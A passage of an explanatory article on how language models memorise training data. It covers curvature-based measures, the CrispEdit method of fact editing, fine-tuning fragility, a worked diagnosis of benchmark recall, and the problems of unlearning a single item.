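The model ends with perfect accuracy on both, but its pre-memorisation accuracy is 80% on A and 20% on B.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on the problem sets GSM8K and MATH, varying the learning rate, the number of passes and the amount of data. Average pre-memorisation accuracy explained 88% to 97% of the variation in test accuracy. For the gap between training and test accuracy on GSM8K, this measure had a correlation of 0.98, compared with −0.72, 0.59 and −0.04 for three older measures.

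This success partly follows from the method, because a training problem that the model has not yet memorised is almost a test problem. Kang and colleagues also chose p to give the best prediction of test accuracy. A value calibrated on one to three training runs also worked for other runs, but each new task or base model needs its own. p concerns only the wording of the solution, so a model that had stored the final number but not the wording would appear to have solved the problem.

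The measure is most useful for examining single examples. Kang and colleagues made the model begin its answers to training problems with "First" or "We know that", which forced it away from the memorised wording. Accuracy dropped much more on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy, which suggests that the model could only repeat the stored solutions to those problems.

The researchers used pre-memorisation accuracy to choose new training data. In each of five rounds, they picked problems with an accuracy below 75%, had a GPT model rephrase them, added the new versions to the training set and retrained. On GSM8K, this method needed half as much data as rephrasing randomly chosen problems to reach the same test accuracy. On the easier levels of MATH, with a different model, it was 1.5 times as data-efficient. It also beat two other ways of selecting difficult problems, but it requires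 repeated training runs.

### Writing new facts into low-curvature directions

If a change to low-curvature weights hardly affects a model's general abilities, an engineer could use those weights to correct facts. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, do this by restricting fine-tuning to such directions:

1. Choose text that represents the abilities to protect, and compute the K-FAC matrices A and G from it for each layer.
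2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the new facts.
3. Rewrite this gradient in terms of the eigenvectors of G and A.
4. Set every component with a curvature score above a cutoff to zero.
5. Convert the gradient back, update the weights and repeat from the second step.

Merullo and colleagues delete the low-curvature components, while CrispEdit writes into them.

In the earlier example of a layer with four weights, the curvature scores were 12, 4, 3 and 1. Changing each weight by 0.1 would raise the loss on protected text by ½ × 0.1² × 20 = 0.1. If CrispEdit blocks the first two changes, the rise is only 0.02. The edit can then change only the other two weights, and may have to change them more.

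The calculation assumes that the loss has no slope, which is rarely true of a language model because training usually stops before the minimum. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure damage with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order effect of a change in the model's outputs, leaving only the curvature term to second order. This makes the constraint easier to justify mathematically, but the slope could still raise the actual loss.

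They edited five MLP layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Wikipedia text to represent the abilities to protect. With 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the results were:

| | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Edited questions, no context | GSM8K | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 73.5% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 43.1% | 9.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
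| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 60.6% | 48.1% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.0% | 57.4% | 76.0% | 67.9% |

In the first two columns, the prompt included a question-answering context. AlphaEdit is stricter, allowing only changes that leave a layer's response to protected inputs the same. CrispEdit took about four minutes once the curvature statistics had been computed. It still protected general abilities when those statistics came from only 100 samples, but not when the researchers left out the projection.

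On another dataset, WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit did worse than AlphaEdit when the prompts left out the question-answering context. It answered 28.4% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 73.9% for AlphaEdit. With the context, CrispEdit answered 77.0% correctly. An edit that works in one kind of prompt may therefore fail in another.

CrispEdit's results show that low-curvature directions can hold specific facts, but not that ordinary training stores facts there. The directions might have been unused before the edits. If they already held rare facts and memorised passages, 3,000 edits should have overwritten some of them, though tests of general ability would probably not detect this. A better experiment would measure recitation and recall of rare facts before and after the edits, and compare any declines with those caused by equally large changes in other directions.

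Deleting low-curvature components cut OLMo-2's score on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, by a third, while CrispEdit left Llama's score intact. This suggests that small changes in low-curvature directions may be harmless even if a model's performance depends on what those directions contain. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the two studies used different models and edited different matrices.

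### Why fine-tuned behaviour disappears

Further training can also undo a repair. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) describes how fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training and bring back abilities that developers had tried to remove.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for the cause in Pythia-70M. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data, then returned to ordinary pretraining text and tracked the loss on the narrow data. If a training step changes the weights by Δ, this loss changes by approximately

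gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is its gradient and H its matrix of second derivatives. The first term is positive when the pretraining text pushes the weights against what the model learned in fine-tuning. The second can be positive even when the two kinds of training don't conflict.

For example, suppose a step of length 0.1 goes in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has a slope of −0.2 and a curvature of 10. The first term is −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02, so the step appears to help. But the second term is ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05, so the step overshoots the minimum and the loss rises by 0.03.

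Both the curvature along these steps and the importance of the second term increased with the share of narrow data in the fine-tuning mix. This could explain why mixing in pretraining text makes fine-tuning last longer. It also resembles the earlier finding that memorised items are sharp for one example and flat on average, but the study measured forgetting, and a behaviour can be fragile without being memorised. The model is also tiny by current standards, with 70 million weights.

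Curvature may also help repair models. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach et al. (2026) use influence functions and second-order optimisation to raise the loss on harmful inputs after fine-tuning. They report that this reduced harmful responses in several model families without reducing performance on the fine-tuned task.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a language model on maths problems. In one public test question, a depot has 14 crates of 36 bottles and a driver takes away 120 bottles. The model correctly answers that 384 are left. When the team rewords the question to be about jars in a warehouse, with the same numbers, the model answers 324. The team wants to know whether the model recalled the first answer. All the figures in this example are invented. The checks that take the least effort come first.

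1. Ask both versions 50 times and try several other rewordings. The model gets the original right 98% of the time and the rewordings 40%. This rules out an unlucky sample, but the new wording might simply be harder.
2. Write new problems of the same kind, each in two wordings. The model gets 46% right in the original style and 42% in the new one. Rewording costs 4 points here and 58 on the public question, so wording alone doesn't explain the failure. The public question could still be unusually easy in its original form.
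3. Keep the original wording but change 14 crates to 17, so that the answer becomes 492. If the model often answers 384, it is almost certainly recalling the old answer. If it never does, recall remains possible, since the models in MemoReason rarely copied a real-world answer into an altered text.
4. Start the model's answer with "First" or "We know that". A large drop on the public question, with little change on the new problems, suggests that the model depends on a stored solution. No drop leaves open that it stored only the final number.
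5. Search the training data for the question. A match shows that the model could have memorised it, not that it did.
6. Fine-tune the original model again without the question and its near-copies. If accuracy on the question falls from 98% to 45%, about the same as on the new problems, most of its success depended on those examples. This is the strongest check, but it doesn't locate the memory in the weights. If the question was in the pretraining data instead, retraining would cost too much, and the team would have to rely on influence functions.

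The curvature edit would add little here, because it also causes arithmetic errors, as in the sheep problem. A wrong answer after the edit could mean that the model had lost either a stored answer or the ability to calculate. The result would suggest recall only if accuracy dropped much more on the public question than on the new problems.

If the checks suggest the model is recalling the answer, removing the question from the training data makes the test score more reliable but doesn't teach the model to solve such problems. To teach this, the team could add varied problems of the same kind, choosing those with low pre-memorisation accuracy. It should then test the model on another set of new problems, because the first set has already influenced the team's decisions.

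### Choosing cutoffs, data and layers

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for separating memorised items from the rest. Kang and colleagues calibrate their threshold against test accuracy, while Garg and colleagues produce a ranking and leave the cutoff to the user. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) covers several stand-ins for the memorisation score, including input curvature, how quickly a network learns an example, and the probability that an attacker can tell the example was in the training data. These measures have different scales, so a cutoff for curvature, which has no upper limit, cannot be applied to a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

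Methods that use weight curvature also depend on the text or images used to compute the statistics. CrispEdit needed few samples, but samples from Wikipedia may not protect an ability that Wikipedia text rarely requires, such as writing in a minor programming language. In image networks, including mislabelled photos in the statistics could blur the separation, which is a problem for anyone using the method to find those photos.

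Choosing which layers to edit is also hard. Merullo and colleagues needed known memorised passages to do it, but an engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault may have none.

### Suppressing memorised text in bulk and deleting one item

Suppose a woman asks a developer to remove her phone number from a language model. The developer can't target a specific number with the curvature edit, and hers might survive it, as a few of the test passages did in OLMo-2 7B. A stricter cutoff would make this less likely, but it would also remove more arithmetic and more unrelated rare facts.

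After unlearning one item, a model should behave as if it had never trained on that item and otherwise stay the same. Methods that start from a list of passages, such as BalancedSubnet, specify what to remove, but they can also make the model worse at handling other text that relies on the same weights. The developer also has to check that the model can't produce the item in response to a differently worded prompt, and repeat this check after any further training.

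CrispEdit could in principle help by raising the loss on the phone number while its projection protects general abilities. Ikram and colleagues suggest using it to edit out harmful outputs, but they only tested it for writing new answers. Even if the edit worked, limiting it to low-curvature directions would not protect other people's phone numbers, because rare items have almost no weight in statistics from general text.
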